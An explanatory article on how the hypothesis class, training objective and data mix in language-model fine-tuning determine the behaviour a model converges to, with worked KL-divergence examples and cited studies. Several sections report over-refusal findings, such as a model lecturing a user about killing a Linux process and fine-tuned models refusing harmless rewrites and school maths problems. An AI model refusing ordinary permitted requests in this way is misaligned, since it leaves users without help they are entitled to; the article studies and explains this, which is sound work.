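# How the hypothesis class used in fine-tuning shapes the behaviour a model converges to

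## What is a hypothesis class in fine-tuning, and what is the result compared with?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge body of documents. Developers use fine-tuning to turn a general text predictor into a more specific tool, such as an assistant that answers questions and refuses dangerous requests. A fine-tuning run changes some or all of the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it computes its outputs. Each setting of those numbers gives one possible model, and the run must end at one of them. Statisticians call this set of possible models a hypothesis class. What a run converges to depends on what the class contains as well as on the data and the training signal, so a model can behave differently from what its developers wanted even with unlimited data.

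### Policies and the class they form

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model as a policy, a term from reinforcement learning that here means a rule for assigning a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one), given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities of an output's tokens gives the probability of the whole output. So for each prompt, a policy gives a probability distribution over all possible outputs, and two models with the same distributions are the same policy, even if their internals differ. The base model is the one a fine-tuning run starts from, whether it has only been pretrained or has already been fine-tuned.

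Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, contrast real models with a "tabular" class, which has a separate adjustable number for every pair of prompt and response and so contains every possible policy. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a single prompt has 10^100 possible responses of twenty tokens, while a model with a trillion parameters has only 10^12 numbers to adjust. The policies the model can produce therefore form a set of far lower dimension than the space of all policies. A particular policy may still lie close to this set, because the difference in dimension doesn't determine the distance. Classical theorems, reviewed by Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, show that neural networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. But those theorems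 let the network grow until the error is small enough, and a fine-tuning run has a network of fixed size.

Developers often narrow the class further by choosing which parameters may change. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for instance, freezes the model's weights and learns only a small correction to add to them.

### What the developers want, what the run optimises, and the target

If developers want an assistant to refuse only dangerous requests, that is the intended objective, whether or not anyone has written it down. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, contrast "How do I shoot someone?", which calls for a refusal, with "Where can I shoot a good photo?", which does not. Models can get this wrong. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reprints a chat model's lecture on the ethics of harming "any other living being" to a user who wanted to kill a Linux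 process.

No computer can optimise a wish, so the run needs a number to push up or down. This number is the training objective, and it comes in three main kinds:

- Imitation (supervised fine-tuning) raises the probability of example responses that people or other models have written.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own responses, scores them with a reward, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely.
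- Preference fitting uses pairs of responses in which someone has marked the better one, and adjusts the policy until its probabilities agree with those choices.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives a common training objective for refusals. It is a weighted sum of two imitation losses, one on harmful queries paired with refusals and one on harmless queries paired with helpful answers. The formula has no separate measure of harm, so a request counts as harmful in training if the people who compiled the data paired it with a refusal.

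The target is the policy that would do best on the training objective if the developers could pick any policy. For imitation, it is the distribution the examples come from. If nine in ten annotators would answer a borderline question about medicine doses and one would refuse, the target refuses that question one time in ten, even though nobody may consider that correct behaviour.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model, and this changes the target too. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) shows that the target is then the base model's distribution with each output's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty, and the results rescaled to sum to one. Suppose the base model refuses a certain dangerous request half the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The probability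 of refusal under the target is 88% with β = 0.5 and 98% with β = 0.25. Some probability of complying remains even though the reward is faultless, and a larger hypothesis class would not remove it, because the penalty is part of the objective.

### Realizable targets and misspecified classes

A target is realizable if the hypothesis class contains it; otherwise the class is misspecified. Gopalan and colleagues consider misspecification typical for language models because the class has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Dymetman also treats it as the normal case in practice.

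The word "misspecified" is confusing because AI safety writers often call a reward "misspecified" when it measures the wrong thing. That fault is better called a wrong objective, and it has nothing to do with the hypothesis class. If annotators refuse every question containing the word "shoot", a class might still contain a policy that copies them perfectly. The target is then realizable and training can succeed completely, but a photographer who uses the word still gets no answer.

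Realizability is also a yes-or-no property, but what usually matters in practice is how closely the class can match the target. A policy that differs very slightly from the target on every prompt doesn't count as the target under the definition, even though it would serve the user perfectly well. So we need a measure of distance from the target.

### Two directions of KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two distributions P and Q over outputs y,

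KL(P || Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) ).

KL divergence is zero when the distributions P and Q are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping P and Q can change the result, so it isn't a distance in the ordinary sense. Forward KL is KL(target || policy), and reverse KL is KL(policy || target).

Go back to the medicine question and count only two outcomes, answering and refusing. The target answers with probability 0.9 and refuses with probability 0.1. Say the trained policy has almost stopped refusing, at 0.999 and 0.001. With natural logarithms:

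- Forward KL = 0.9 · log(0.9/0.999) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.001) = −0.094 + 0.461 = 0.367
- Reverse KL = 0.999 · log(0.999/0.9) + 0.001 · log(0.001/0.1) = 0.104 − 0.005 ≈ 0.100

Forward KL is nearly four times as large as reverse KL, because the policy almost never refuses, while the target refuses one time in ten. If the target instead refuses once in a thousand times and the policy once in ten, the two values swap. Reverse KL is then larger, because the policy refuses much more often than the target. A policy that never refuses has an infinite forward KL from the original target, but its reverse KL is only 0.105.

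The direction of the KL depends on the kind of training. The expected imitation loss equals the forward KL plus the entropy of the data (a measure of how spread out the data are). Changing the policy doesn't change the entropy, so lowering the loss lowers the forward KL. For reinforcement learning with the penalty, Dymetman shows that maximising the objective within any class is the same as minimising the reverse KL to the reweighted base model. Swamy and colleagues also describe preference fitting as a forward KL problem, but with probabilities of which response in a pair wins. When the target lies outside the class, the member closest to it by the relevant measure is called its projection.

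### Four gaps between the result and the intention

The standard way to divide up a learner's error comes from Bottou and Bousquet (2007), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. They compare four functions: the best one possible, the best one in the chosen family, the one in the family that fits the training sample best, and the one that the algorithm actually returns. Each step down this list costs something. In the terms used here, with L for the expected training loss,

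L(result) − L(target) = [L(best in class) − L(target)] + [L(best fit to sample) − L(best in class)] + [L(result) − L(best fit to sample)].

The bracketed terms are the approximation, estimation and optimisation gaps. The intermediate terms cancel, so the equation always holds. Nineteen years later, Jiao and colleagues still organise the theory of deep networks around the same three errors, but they call the estimation gap "statistical error".

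Suppose, in a deliberately simple hypothesis class, fine-tuning can change only one parameter: the probability of refusal, which is the same for every prompt. Half of all prompts are dangerous, and the target behaviour is to refuse exactly those. The training sample happens to contain six dangerous prompts and four harmless ones, and training stops slightly short of the best fit.

| Policy | Refuses | Expected loss | Gap added |
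|---|---|---|---|
| Target | all dangerous prompts, no harmless ones | 0 | |
| Best in class | 50% of everything | 0.693 | approximation, 0.693 |
| Best fit to the ten examples | 60% of everything | 0.714 | estimation, 0.020 |
| Result of training | 70% of everything | 0.780 | optimisation, 0.067 |

If the sample had ten million examples instead of ten, the share of dangerous prompts in it would be very close to one half, the best fit would move to about 50%, and the estimation gap would nearly disappear. The approximation gap would still be 0.693, because it compares two policies on the whole distribution of prompts and doesn't depend on the sample. For the simplest families that Bottou and Bousquet analyse, with d adjustable parameters and n examples, the estimation error is at most a constant times √(d/n), so a hundred times the data cuts that bound to a tenth. The bound applies to families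 that are linear in their parameters, which language models are not, but the logic of the decomposition doesn't depend on it.

A larger class shrinks the approximation gap but usually widens the estimation gap. The optimisation gap depends on how long and how well the run searches. Extra data can widen this gap if computing time is fixed, because more examples leave less time to fit them precisely. Chance matters too, and *A Risk Decomposition Framework for Pre-Hoc Fine-Tuning Prediction* (2026) notes that identical fine-tuning configurations can lead to substantially different outcomes.

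The three gaps above measure the result against the target. The developers care about the intended behaviour, so there is a fourth gap, the specification gap, between the target and what they intended. It doesn't simply add to the other three, because it is measured on a different scale. The training loss may count a wrongly refused photography question and a detailed answer to a would-be poisoner as equally bad, but the developers surely don't, so a small training loss can be a disaster by their standards. Missing a bad target can also bring the model nearer to what they wanted.

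More data of the same kind won't close the specification gap, because it only specifies the same target more precisely. Developers can close the gap with a different kind of data, but that changes the training objective.

A wrongly refused question can come from any of the four. The annotators may have been overcautious, the class may be unable to separate the two senses of "shoot", the sample may have included too few harmless look-alikes, or the run may have stopped too soon. Refusal counts alone can't show which of these happened. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Hasan and Biswas, 2026) audited 21 open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and found that the share of harmless prompts refused ranged from 0.26% to 40.70%, with almost no correlation (−0.03) between this share and the share of harmful prompts answered unsafely. On a benchmark of borderline requests,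 both shares were under 1% for Qwen-2.5-7B, which has about seven billion parameters, so small size is unlikely to explain the failures of similar-sized models. Hasan and Biswas point to post-training objectives instead, but the models also differ in data, architecture and training history, so I don't consider the comparison even suggestive evidence for that explanation.

### Ties

Bottou and Bousquet assume, for simplicity, that each of their best functions is unique. In fine-tuning this is often false. Suppose the training file contains only dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal. A policy that refuses dangerous requests and answers everything else fits the file perfectly, and so does a policy that refuses everything. If the class contains both, either one can have approximation, estimation and optimisation gaps of zero, even though the first would answer a question about photography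 and the second would refuse it. Adding a million more dangerous requests with refusals would not make either policy fit better than the other.

Xue and colleagues ran a very similar experiment. They took a version of Llama 3 that readily complies with harmful requests, fine-tuned it only on harmful queries with refusals, and then tested it on harmless rewrites of the same queries. For example, a request for ways to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became one about opening the cabinet legally and securely. The model refused 3.63% of the rewrites before fine-tuning and 100% afterwards. When they added general harmless instructions to the training data, it still refused 71.37%. Those instructions rule out a policy of refusing everything, but not a policy of refusing whatever resembles the harmful queries.

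Harmless examples reduced refusals more when they bore on the distinction between harmful and harmless requests. In a further comparison, Xue and colleagues replaced a general set of about 22,000 instructions with 248 examples built from the harmless rewrites, and refusals of school mathematics problems fell from 95.75% to 0.99%. Refusals on a harder set of borderline requests fell less, from 99.85% to 59.21%, and the success rate of attacks on one benchmark of harmful prompts rose from 1.36% to 7.95%. Refusal rates don't prove that the two policies had exactly the same training loss, and it is odd that the model refused mathematics problems at all, given how little they resemble harmful requests.

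Ties also arise among responses to a single prompt. Dymetman points out that if a reward only records pass or fail, a policy that always gives the same passing answer gets the same perfect score as one that spreads its probability over all passing answers. Infinitely many policies in between get that score too. The penalty for diverging from the base model breaks this tie in favour of policies closer to that model. But a run computes the penalty on its training prompts, so the penalty doesn't directly constrain behaviour on kinds of prompts that never come up in training.

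## What does training converge to when the target lies outside the class?

A policy with one refusal rate for every prompt can't match a target that refuses only dangerous requests, however many examples it trains on. For imitation, a theorem from econometrics describes what training converges to instead. In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models*, White (1982) studied the method of choosing whichever member of a class gives the observed data the highest probability, without the classical assumption that the class contains the distribution that produced the data. Under certain conditions, the estimate still converges to the forward-KL projection of that distribution onto the class. Supervised fine-tuning is maximum likelihood on example responses, so its best fit approaches the projection of the target as the amount of data grows.

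### White's theorem and its conditions

Write P for the target, π_θ for the policy with parameters θ, and y₁, …, yₙ for n examples drawn from P. Maximum likelihood picks the θ with the highest average log-probability,

(1/n) · Σ log π_θ(yᵢ).

As n grows, this average approaches its expected value under P. That expected value is the negative of the expected imitation loss, so it is highest where the forward KL is lowest.

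One step in this argument needs care. The average has to approach its expected value for all members of the class together, because otherwise some bad policy could win on each new sample by luck. Ono, Minami and Hino (2022), in *One-bit Submission for Locally Private Quasi-MLE*, restate the conditions that White used to rule this out:

- The examples are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
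- The parameters range over a closed and bounded set, and the probability of each output changes continuously with them.
- A single function with a finite average bounds the size of every member's log-probabilities.
- Exactly one parameter setting has the highest expected log-probability.

Fine-tuning roughly meets the first three conditions. Training files contain near-duplicates, so the effective amount of data is smaller than the number of examples suggests. A language model gives every token a probability above zero, which keeps the log-probabilities finite. The fourth condition fails as stated, because swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the parameters but not the policy. Having different parameters that produce the same policy does no harm, since users interact only with the policy.

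The theorem applies to the best fit to the sample. A training run may not find that fit, so an optimisation gap can remain even with unlimited data.

### When two different policies tie

*The Statistical Compass* (2026) defines the "pseudo-true parameter" as any minimiser of the KL divergence from the truth, so there can be more than one. If two minimisers give different policies, the model's behaviour depends on which one training converges to.

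*Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives an example in which the class contains only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that lands heads 80% of the time, and the real coin is fair. Both members have a forward KL of 0.22 from the truth. After any number of flips, the likelihood of the second coin divided by that of the first is 4^(heads − tails). In 10,000 flips of a fair coin, heads and tails typically differ by about 100. Although both coins are equally wrong, one then comes out ahead by a factor of about 10^60, which looks like overwhelming evidence. More flips won't produce a stable estimate, because the lead keeps switching between heads and tails however long the experiment lasts, and the estimate switches with it.

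When several policies in the class tie for the lowest forward KL from the target, the KL still converges to that minimum, but the policy may not converge. If fine-tuning could reach only refusal rates of 20% and 80% on a borderline question, and the target were 50%, two teams training on independent samples of the same size could end up with almost the same training loss but one model that refuses 20% of the time and another that refuses 80%.

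In a convex class, two members can't tie for the lowest forward KL if they differ on outputs that the target produces. A class is convex if it contains every mixture of any two of its members, where a mixture is a policy that picks one of the two at random and answers as that one would. A mixture of two such members has a lower forward KL than the average of their separate values, so if they tied, the mixture would be better than both. In the coin example, an even mixture lands heads half the time, which matches the target exactly, but the class doesn't contain it. A neural network of fixed size may not be able to reproduce a mixture of two others of the same size, so developers can't assume that their class is convex.

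Statisticians have found similar trouble in Bayesian inference, which spreads belief over the whole class instead of picking one member. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) explains why to expect belief to gather near the members with the lowest KL. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (2013) proves results of this kind for convex or compact classes and, with an extra assumption, for non-convex ones. But belief can also fail to gather there. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* describes a 2007 result by Grünwald and Langford, who built an infinite-dimensional class in which most of the belief stays on one bad member or another forever. A fine-tuning run has finitely many parameters and returns only one setting of them, so this result shows what can happen in large non-convex classes but doesn't predict what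 language models will do.

### Two words drawn separately

The statistician Shalizi, who reviewed White's later book on the subject, describes the limit as "the best approximation to the truth". It is the best as measured by forward KL, and the best policy in the same class by another measure can be very different.

Suppose a model answers a question with two words, each "yes" or "no". The target gives "yes yes" and "no no" a probability of 0.49 each, and the two mixed answers 0.01 each. Every model in the class draws the two words independently, so the class has only two adjustable numbers, the probability of "yes" in each position, and neither can make the second word depend on the first as it does in the target.

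Under the target, each word is "yes" half the time. The forward KL is lowest when the policy reproduces those two frequencies, so the projection gives every answer a probability of 0.25:

forward KL = 0.98 · log(0.49/0.25) + 0.02 · log(0.01/0.25) = 0.659 − 0.064 = 0.595

Half of the outputs are now mixed, compared with 2% under the target. The reverse KL of this uniform policy is

0.5 · log(0.25/0.49) + 0.5 · log(0.25/0.01) = −0.336 + 1.609 = 1.273.

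A policy that strongly prefers one word does much better by this measure. The minimum is at a probability of about 0.976 for "yes" in both positions, where the terms for "yes yes", "no no" and the two mixed answers are

0.953 · log(0.953/0.49) + 0.0006 · log(0.0006/0.49) + 0.047 · log(0.0234/0.01) = 0.633 − 0.004 + 0.040 = 0.669.

| | Target | Forward-KL solution | Reverse-KL solution |
|---|---|---|---|
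| "yes yes" | 49% | 25% | 95.3% |
| "no no" | 49% | 25% | 0.06% |
| Mixed answers | 2% | 50% | 4.7% |
| Forward KL | 0 | 0.595 | 2.963 |
| Reverse KL | 0 | 1.273 | 0.669 |

Under the reverse-KL solution, about 95% of the outputs agree, but one of the two good answers almost never appears. A mirror-image policy that prefers "no" has the same reverse KL, so there are two projections, and which one a run reaches depends on where it starts. Forward KL has only one projection here, even though the class isn't convex (it contains "always yes yes" and "always no no" but not an even mixture of them). Convexity is therefore sufficient to prevent ties, but not necessary.

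A policy that always answered "yes yes" would have a reverse KL of log(1/0.49) = 0.713, slightly worse than the optimum. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on video generation, proves the general result. If the target mixes several components that don't overlap and the policy can reproduce only one of them, the reverse KL is −log(weight of that component), so reproducing the heaviest component minimises it. The formula depends only on that component's weight, so splitting "no no" into fifty different good answers would leave the reverse KL of always answering "yes yes" at 0.713.

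Which solution is better depends on how the answers are used. If the words tell a patient whether to take a drug and whether to take it daily, a mixed answer could be dangerous, and the reverse-KL policy produces far fewer mixed answers. But if the two good answers are two sides of a political question, the same policy leaves one side out.

*Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) uses the common names for the two tendencies, "mode-covering" for forward KL and "mode-seeking" for reverse KL, where a mode is a peak of the distribution. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that which of the two loses more of what a model could do before depends on the class. The paper represented old knowledge and a new task as two bell curves and trained a policy towards the new one. When the policy was a single bell curve, the policy's overlap with the old curve fell by 0.64 under forward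 KL and 0.70 under reverse KL, at the same level of success on the new task. When the policy had two bell curves, the overlap fell by 0.12 under forward KL, while reverse KL left the old curve largely intact because it could move the second curve without moving the first.

Chen and colleagues took these measurements before training converged, and two bell curves are a very crude approximation of a language model. But they also found that reinforcement learning forgot less than imitation in Llama and Qwen models of up to eight billion parameters. Their ablations suggest that this is because reinforcement learning trains on the model's own outputs, and that the KL penalty contributes little.

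Real language models condition each word on the previous words, so they could learn the two-word target easily. But a limit on memory can still put a target outside the class. In a toy model by Dymetman, each token depends only on the one before it, and the target requires the first and third tokens to match. They match only 39% of the time under the forward-KL projection, compared with about 35% under the base model.

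### One refusal rate for every request

So far there has been only one prompt. With many prompts, as *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) sets out, imitation minimises the forward KL averaged over the training prompts:

Σ d(x) · KL( P(·|x) || π_θ(·|x) ), where d(x) is the share of prompt x in the training data.

The shares act as weights. These weights don't matter if the class can match the target on every prompt, because every term can then be zero at once. If a better fit on some prompts means a worse fit on others, the weights determine the compromise.

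Take again the class with a single refusal rate r for all requests, and a target that refuses exactly the dangerous ones. If a share s of the training requests is dangerous, the expected loss is

−(1 − s) · log(1 − r) − s · log(r),

and setting its derivative to zero gives r = s. A training mix of 90% safe requests therefore produces a refusal rate of 10%, where the even mix produced 50%.

With the 90% mix, the model refuses one safe request in ten and answers nine dangerous requests in ten. It therefore handles 18% of all requests wrongly, but an evaluator who only counted refusals would miss this, because the model's overall refusal rate is 10%, the same as the target's. The projection also doesn't have the fewest errors in its class. A model that never refused would be wrong on just 10% of requests, but its forward KL is infinite because the target sometimes refuses.

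More data brings the fitted rate closer to 10%, which is wrong for both kinds of request. With 100 training requests, chance moves the rate by about three percentage points either way, and with 10,000 by about 0.3 points. White also proved that, under some further smoothness conditions, the estimate's spread around its limit is proportional to 1/√n.

Reverse KL can't rank the members of this class because it is infinite for all of them. Any refusal rate gives some probability to refusing safe requests or to answering dangerous ones, and the target never does either. Dymetman points out the same obstacle for any target that rules some outputs out completely. (The KL penalty in reinforcement learning avoids it because the resulting target gives some probability to everything the base model might produce.) If the target instead refuses 1% of safe requests and 99% of dangerous ones, both measures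 are finite, but with 90% safe requests their minima are at different refusal rates. Minimising forward KL averages the target's refusal rates, which gives 10.8%. Minimising reverse KL averages their log-odds, log(rate/(1 − rate)), which gives a refusal rate of 2.5%.

The calculation for a model with a single refusal rate also applies to any two groups of prompts that a class can't tell apart. If a model couldn't separate questions about shooting photographs from questions about shooting people, its refusal rate on both would depend on their proportions in the training data, and adding photography questions would make it answer more of the violent ones. The trade-off that Xue and colleagues found when they added harmless examples fits this pattern, but a class that could separate the two groups perfectly might also show it if there were too little data or training stopped early.

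Developers who know the mix of requests that users will send can correct for a different mix in training. They multiply the loss on each kind of request by its share in use divided by its share in training. If the training mix is even and 90% of real requests are safe, the weights are 1.8 for safe requests and 0.2 for dangerous ones, and the fitted refusal rate moves from 50% to 10%. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that unweighted maximum likelihood is no longer the best choice when the class is misspecified, and that weighting can be optimal, though it proves optimality only for specially constructed cases. Weighting also requires every kind of request to appear in training, and it only changes which compromise the model reaches. A refusal rate of 10% fits the real mix better than 50% does, but the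 model still answers nine in ten dangerous requests.

### What changes when the class contains the target

If the class instead has two refusal rates, one for safe requests and one for dangerous ones, imitation converges to 0% and 100% for any training mix that includes both kinds. With the softer target of 1% and 99%, reverse KL is also minimized exactly at that target. The same holds for any realizable target, because both divergences are zero at the target and positive everywhere else, whatever positive weights the two kinds of request have. If the training file contains no dangerous requests, the refusal rate for them doesn't affect the loss and could be anything.

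The mix still affects how much data the run needs. Ge and colleagues prove that, in a realizable class, the excess loss in use after training on n examples is at most a constant times Tr(I_T · I_S⁻¹)/n, up to a logarithmic factor. I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training mix and the mix in use, and they measure how much one example reveals about the parameters. For the class with two refusal rates, and a target whose rates lie strictly between 0% and 100%, the trace is the share in use divided by the share in training, summed over the two kinds of request. It equals 2 if the mixes match. If half of the real requests are dangerous but only 1% of the training requests are, it is 0.5/0.99 + 0.5/0.01 ≈ 50.5, so the same guarantee takes about 25 times as much data. In this setting, no method beats plain maximum likelihood by more than a constant factor, and weighting the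 examples tends to waste data.

Ge and colleagues argue that large models are expressive enough to make real problems "approximately" well-specified, which can be true even if the target lies just outside the class. This guarantees less about a kind of request the rarer it is in training. Suppose some member of the class has a forward KL of at most 0.001 from the target on every kind of request. The projection's average KL is then also at most 0.001, so its KL on a kind of request with training share s is at most 0.001/s. If s is one half, that is 0.002, and Pinsker's inequality (which bounds differences in probability by the square root of half the KL) keeps the refusal rate within about three percentage points of the target's. If s is 1%, the error could be as large as 22 points, and if s is one in 10,000, the bound allows any refusal rate. These are worst cases, and the actual errors may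 be far smaller. But even if a class is close enough to the target for everyday requests, behaviour on rare, dangerous ones can still depend on the training mix.

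## What happens when a model cannot reproduce its demonstrator?

Supervised fine-tuning is next-token prediction on demonstrations. For a prompt x and a demonstration with tokens y₁, …, y_H, the loss is

−Σ log π_θ(y_h | x, y₁, …, y_{h−1}),

with one term for each of the H tokens. In training, the earlier tokens in each term always come from the demonstrator, the person or model that wrote the example. In use, they come from the model itself. If it writes something the demonstrator would never have written, it has to continue from a text unlike any in the training data.

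### Small errors in long outputs

Suppose each token has a 0.001 chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A 1,000-token output then has a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of containing at least one error. If each error affects only its own token, the output has one wrong token on average. But if the first error means that it and every later token are wrong, as can happen with a wrong figure early in a calculation, the average is 368. In that case, a 1,000-token output has on average 75 times as many wrong tokens as a 100-token output.

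*When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* (Zhang, Gai and colleagues, 2026) summarises the classical theory, which goes back to Ross and Bagnell. A learner with an error rate of ε per step on the expert's texts can accumulate a total error on the order of H²ε over H steps when it acts on its own. If it can ask the expert what to do in the situations it reaches, the total falls to the order of μHε, where μ is small if the expert can easily recover from a mistake.

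Language models do sometimes recover from their mistakes. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that the calculation with independent errors is too pessimistic, because models often correct themselves partway through an output and only a small share of tokens matters to the whole. Measurements on tasks where every step counts have mostly found the opposite. In *LongProc* (2025), a benchmark of long procedures, the error rate per entry generally rose with the length of the output. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy was near perfect on short sequences and then fell more steeply than independent errors would produce. Both findings may be right for different tasks, since a mistake in one sentence usually does less damage to an essay than a mistake in one sum does to a chain of sums.

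Error rates could also rise because models struggle with long texts. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) separated this from the effect of earlier mistakes by rewriting the model's previous answers to contain a chosen share of errors. After 100 turns, models were less accurate than at the start even with an error-free history, and less accurate still when the history contained errors. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that corrupting earlier answers hurt later ones more than correcting them helped.

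### Why next-token prediction can pick the wrong member of the class

Errors don't have to grow with length. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024), by Foster, Block and Misra, starts from the fact that supervised fine-tuning is maximum likelihood over whole outputs, and proves a guarantee for realizable targets. With n demonstrations and a class of |Π| policies, the best fit satisfies

D² ≤ 2 · log(|Π|/δ)/n

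with probability at least 1 − δ. Here D² is the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))² over whole outputs y, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 2. With a million policies, 10,000 demonstrations and δ = 1%, D² is at most 0.0037. Any quality score between 0 and 1 is then at most 0.06 lower on average for the model than for the demonstrator, whether the outputs have ten tokens or ten thousand.

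In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied this guarantee when the class doesn't contain the demonstrator. They found classes whose best member has a squared distance of at most ε² from the demonstrator, but where next-token prediction, even with unlimited data, picks a member whose squared distance is on the order of ε²H, capped at a constant.

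Suppose the hypothesis class contains only two policies, and the demonstrator has exactly one answer to each prompt. The "specialist" policy copies the demonstrator perfectly on 99% of prompts, but on the other 1%, which are tax questions, it gives each correct token a probability of 0.05. The "generalist" policy gives each correct token a probability of 0.98 on every prompt.

| | Specialist | Generalist |
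|---|---|---|
| Expected loss per token | 0.030 | 0.020 |
| Answers reproduced, 10 tokens | 99% | 82% |
| Answers reproduced, 100 tokens | 99% | 13% |

Next-token prediction chooses the generalist at every length. With 100-token answers, a single tax question costs the specialist a loss of about 300, which is more than the generalist loses on a hundred prompts together. A user who wants whole answers to be right would much rather have the specialist. (A large transformer can tell tax questions from other questions and could probably combine the two policies, so the example only applies where a class really forces such a choice.)

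Unlimited computation would largely solve the problem. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt the ρ-estimator from statistics, which compares the probabilities that two policies give to whole outputs and limits how much any one output can count. In the example, it would choose the specialist for answers of 10 or 100 tokens. In general, the squared distance between the policy it chooses and the demonstrator is at most a constant times the smallest in the class, plus a term that shrinks with more data. But the method has to compare every candidate policy with its strongest alternative, which is impractical for a neural network.

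Methods that need less computation do worse. For simple models that learn only the weights on fixed features, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, the factor must grow substantially with the length H for any polynomial-time algorithm. They leave open whether such an algorithm could achieve a factor such as √H. They also give an algorithm for a two-token vocabulary that learns the output in blocks of K tokens and cuts the factor from H to H/K. For 1,000 tokens and blocks of ten, the factor falls from 1,000 to 100, but the computing time is on the order of e^100, or about 10^43 steps, ignoring constants and logarithms.

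These are worst cases, and some are far from real language models. The proof that every loss computed token by token can multiply the error by H uses a class with separate parameters for each position, while a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. The best member of that class is within 2^−H of the demonstrator. For 100 tokens this is about 10^−30, so multiplying it by 100 makes no practical difference. The hardness result doesn't cover learners with access to the demonstrator's probabilities, which developers often have when the demonstrator is another model.

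### When the learner must do something different

A learner that can't reproduce its demonstrator will make mistakes, and some matter more than others. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) argues that the learner can only find out which mistakes matter most by acting. Its examples come from robotics. A humanoid robot that can't jump like a human basketball player gains little from practising the end of a dunk and should learn a layup instead.

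Without further assumptions, no efficient method exists. For some tasks of H steps and classes of 2^H policies, any algorithm needs on the order of 2^H queries to get close to the best result, even if it can question the expert. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore introduce a condition called reward-agnostic policy completeness. It concerns two possible improvements to a policy in the states that the expert visits, one from taking the best action in every state and the other from switching to the best policy in the class. The completeness error ε_Π is the largest difference between these improvements over all policies in the class and all reward functions under consideration. It can be small even if no policy in the class acts like the expert, as long as the class contains alternatives that earn almost as much reward.

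Their algorithm, GUITAR, alternates between two steps. It first learns a reward that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's, and then improves the learner on that reward by reinforcement learning, starting from chosen points in the middle of the task. With unlimited expert data, the learner's shortfall in value is at most

H · ε_Π + H² · ε + H · √(ln|R|/n),

where ε is the error of the reinforcement learning step, |R| the number of possible rewards and n the number of rounds. More computation shrinks the second and third terms, but not the first, which comes from the class. If ε_Π stays bounded, the first term grows in proportion to H and not to H².

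In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze in which a wall blocked the expert's route. The expert could score 1.0, and the learner could score at most 0.9 by taking another route. GUITAR was the only interactive method that solved the maze, and a version that started from the expert's states failed. In a second experiment, the learner had different limbs and joint ranges from the expert, and GUITAR learned faster than a method that always started from the beginning. But in these runs, the experimenters had first trained the best policy available to the learner and used its states as starting points. Developers who already had that policy would hardly need the algorithm. The analysis also doesn't account for whether any policy can recover from a mistake, so it doesn't capture tasks in which a single mistake causes failure.

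Developers can easily start a language model in the middle of an answer by giving it a partial one. If the model can't write the expert's partial answers, the natural choice is to give it ones that it would write itself.

### Distillation into a smaller model

In distillation, developers train a student model to imitate a stronger and usually larger teacher, because small models cost less to run. If they fine-tune the student on the teacher's outputs, it converges to the forward-KL projection of the teacher. In *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023), Agarwal and colleagues introduced generalised knowledge distillation, in which the student writes the outputs and the teacher supplies its next-token probabilities at each point. *How Much Does the Hint Matter?* (2026) recounts that they also analysed which divergence to use, and that the paper on another method, MiniLLM, argued for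 reverse KL.

Training on the student's own outputs, or on-policy distillation, compares the two models on texts that the student actually reaches. With reverse KL as the loss for each token, the terms add up to the reverse KL of whole outputs:

KL(student || teacher) = E[ Σ log( student(y_h | …) / teacher(y_h | …) ) ],

where the average is over outputs from the student. The objective is therefore the reverse-KL projection, a connection that *Understanding Off- vs On-Policy Distillation* (2026) also makes. This projection can be very different from the forward-KL one if the class lacks the teacher.

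Suppose a teacher solves 70% of problems by algebra and 30% by trial and error. The student can copy the trial and error, and gets 90% of answers right that way. When it uses algebra, it gets 10% right, and its algebra has a reverse KL of 3 from the teacher's. Supervised fine-tuning reproduces the teacher's frequencies, so the student uses algebra 70% of the time and gets 34% of all answers right. Minimising reverse KL instead makes the probability of algebra proportional to 0.7 · exp(−3), so the student uses algebra 10% of the time and gets 82% of all answers right.

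Errors don't compound in this example, because only the choice of method matters. Zhang and colleagues prove that imitation from a fixed dataset can fail for this reason even if they treat the whole response as a single action. If the teacher rarely gives responses that the student could learn, the dataset contains few of them. Roughly speaking, for training on the student's outputs to succeed, the teacher's preferences must match the real reward or differ from it only in ways that the student can't reproduce.

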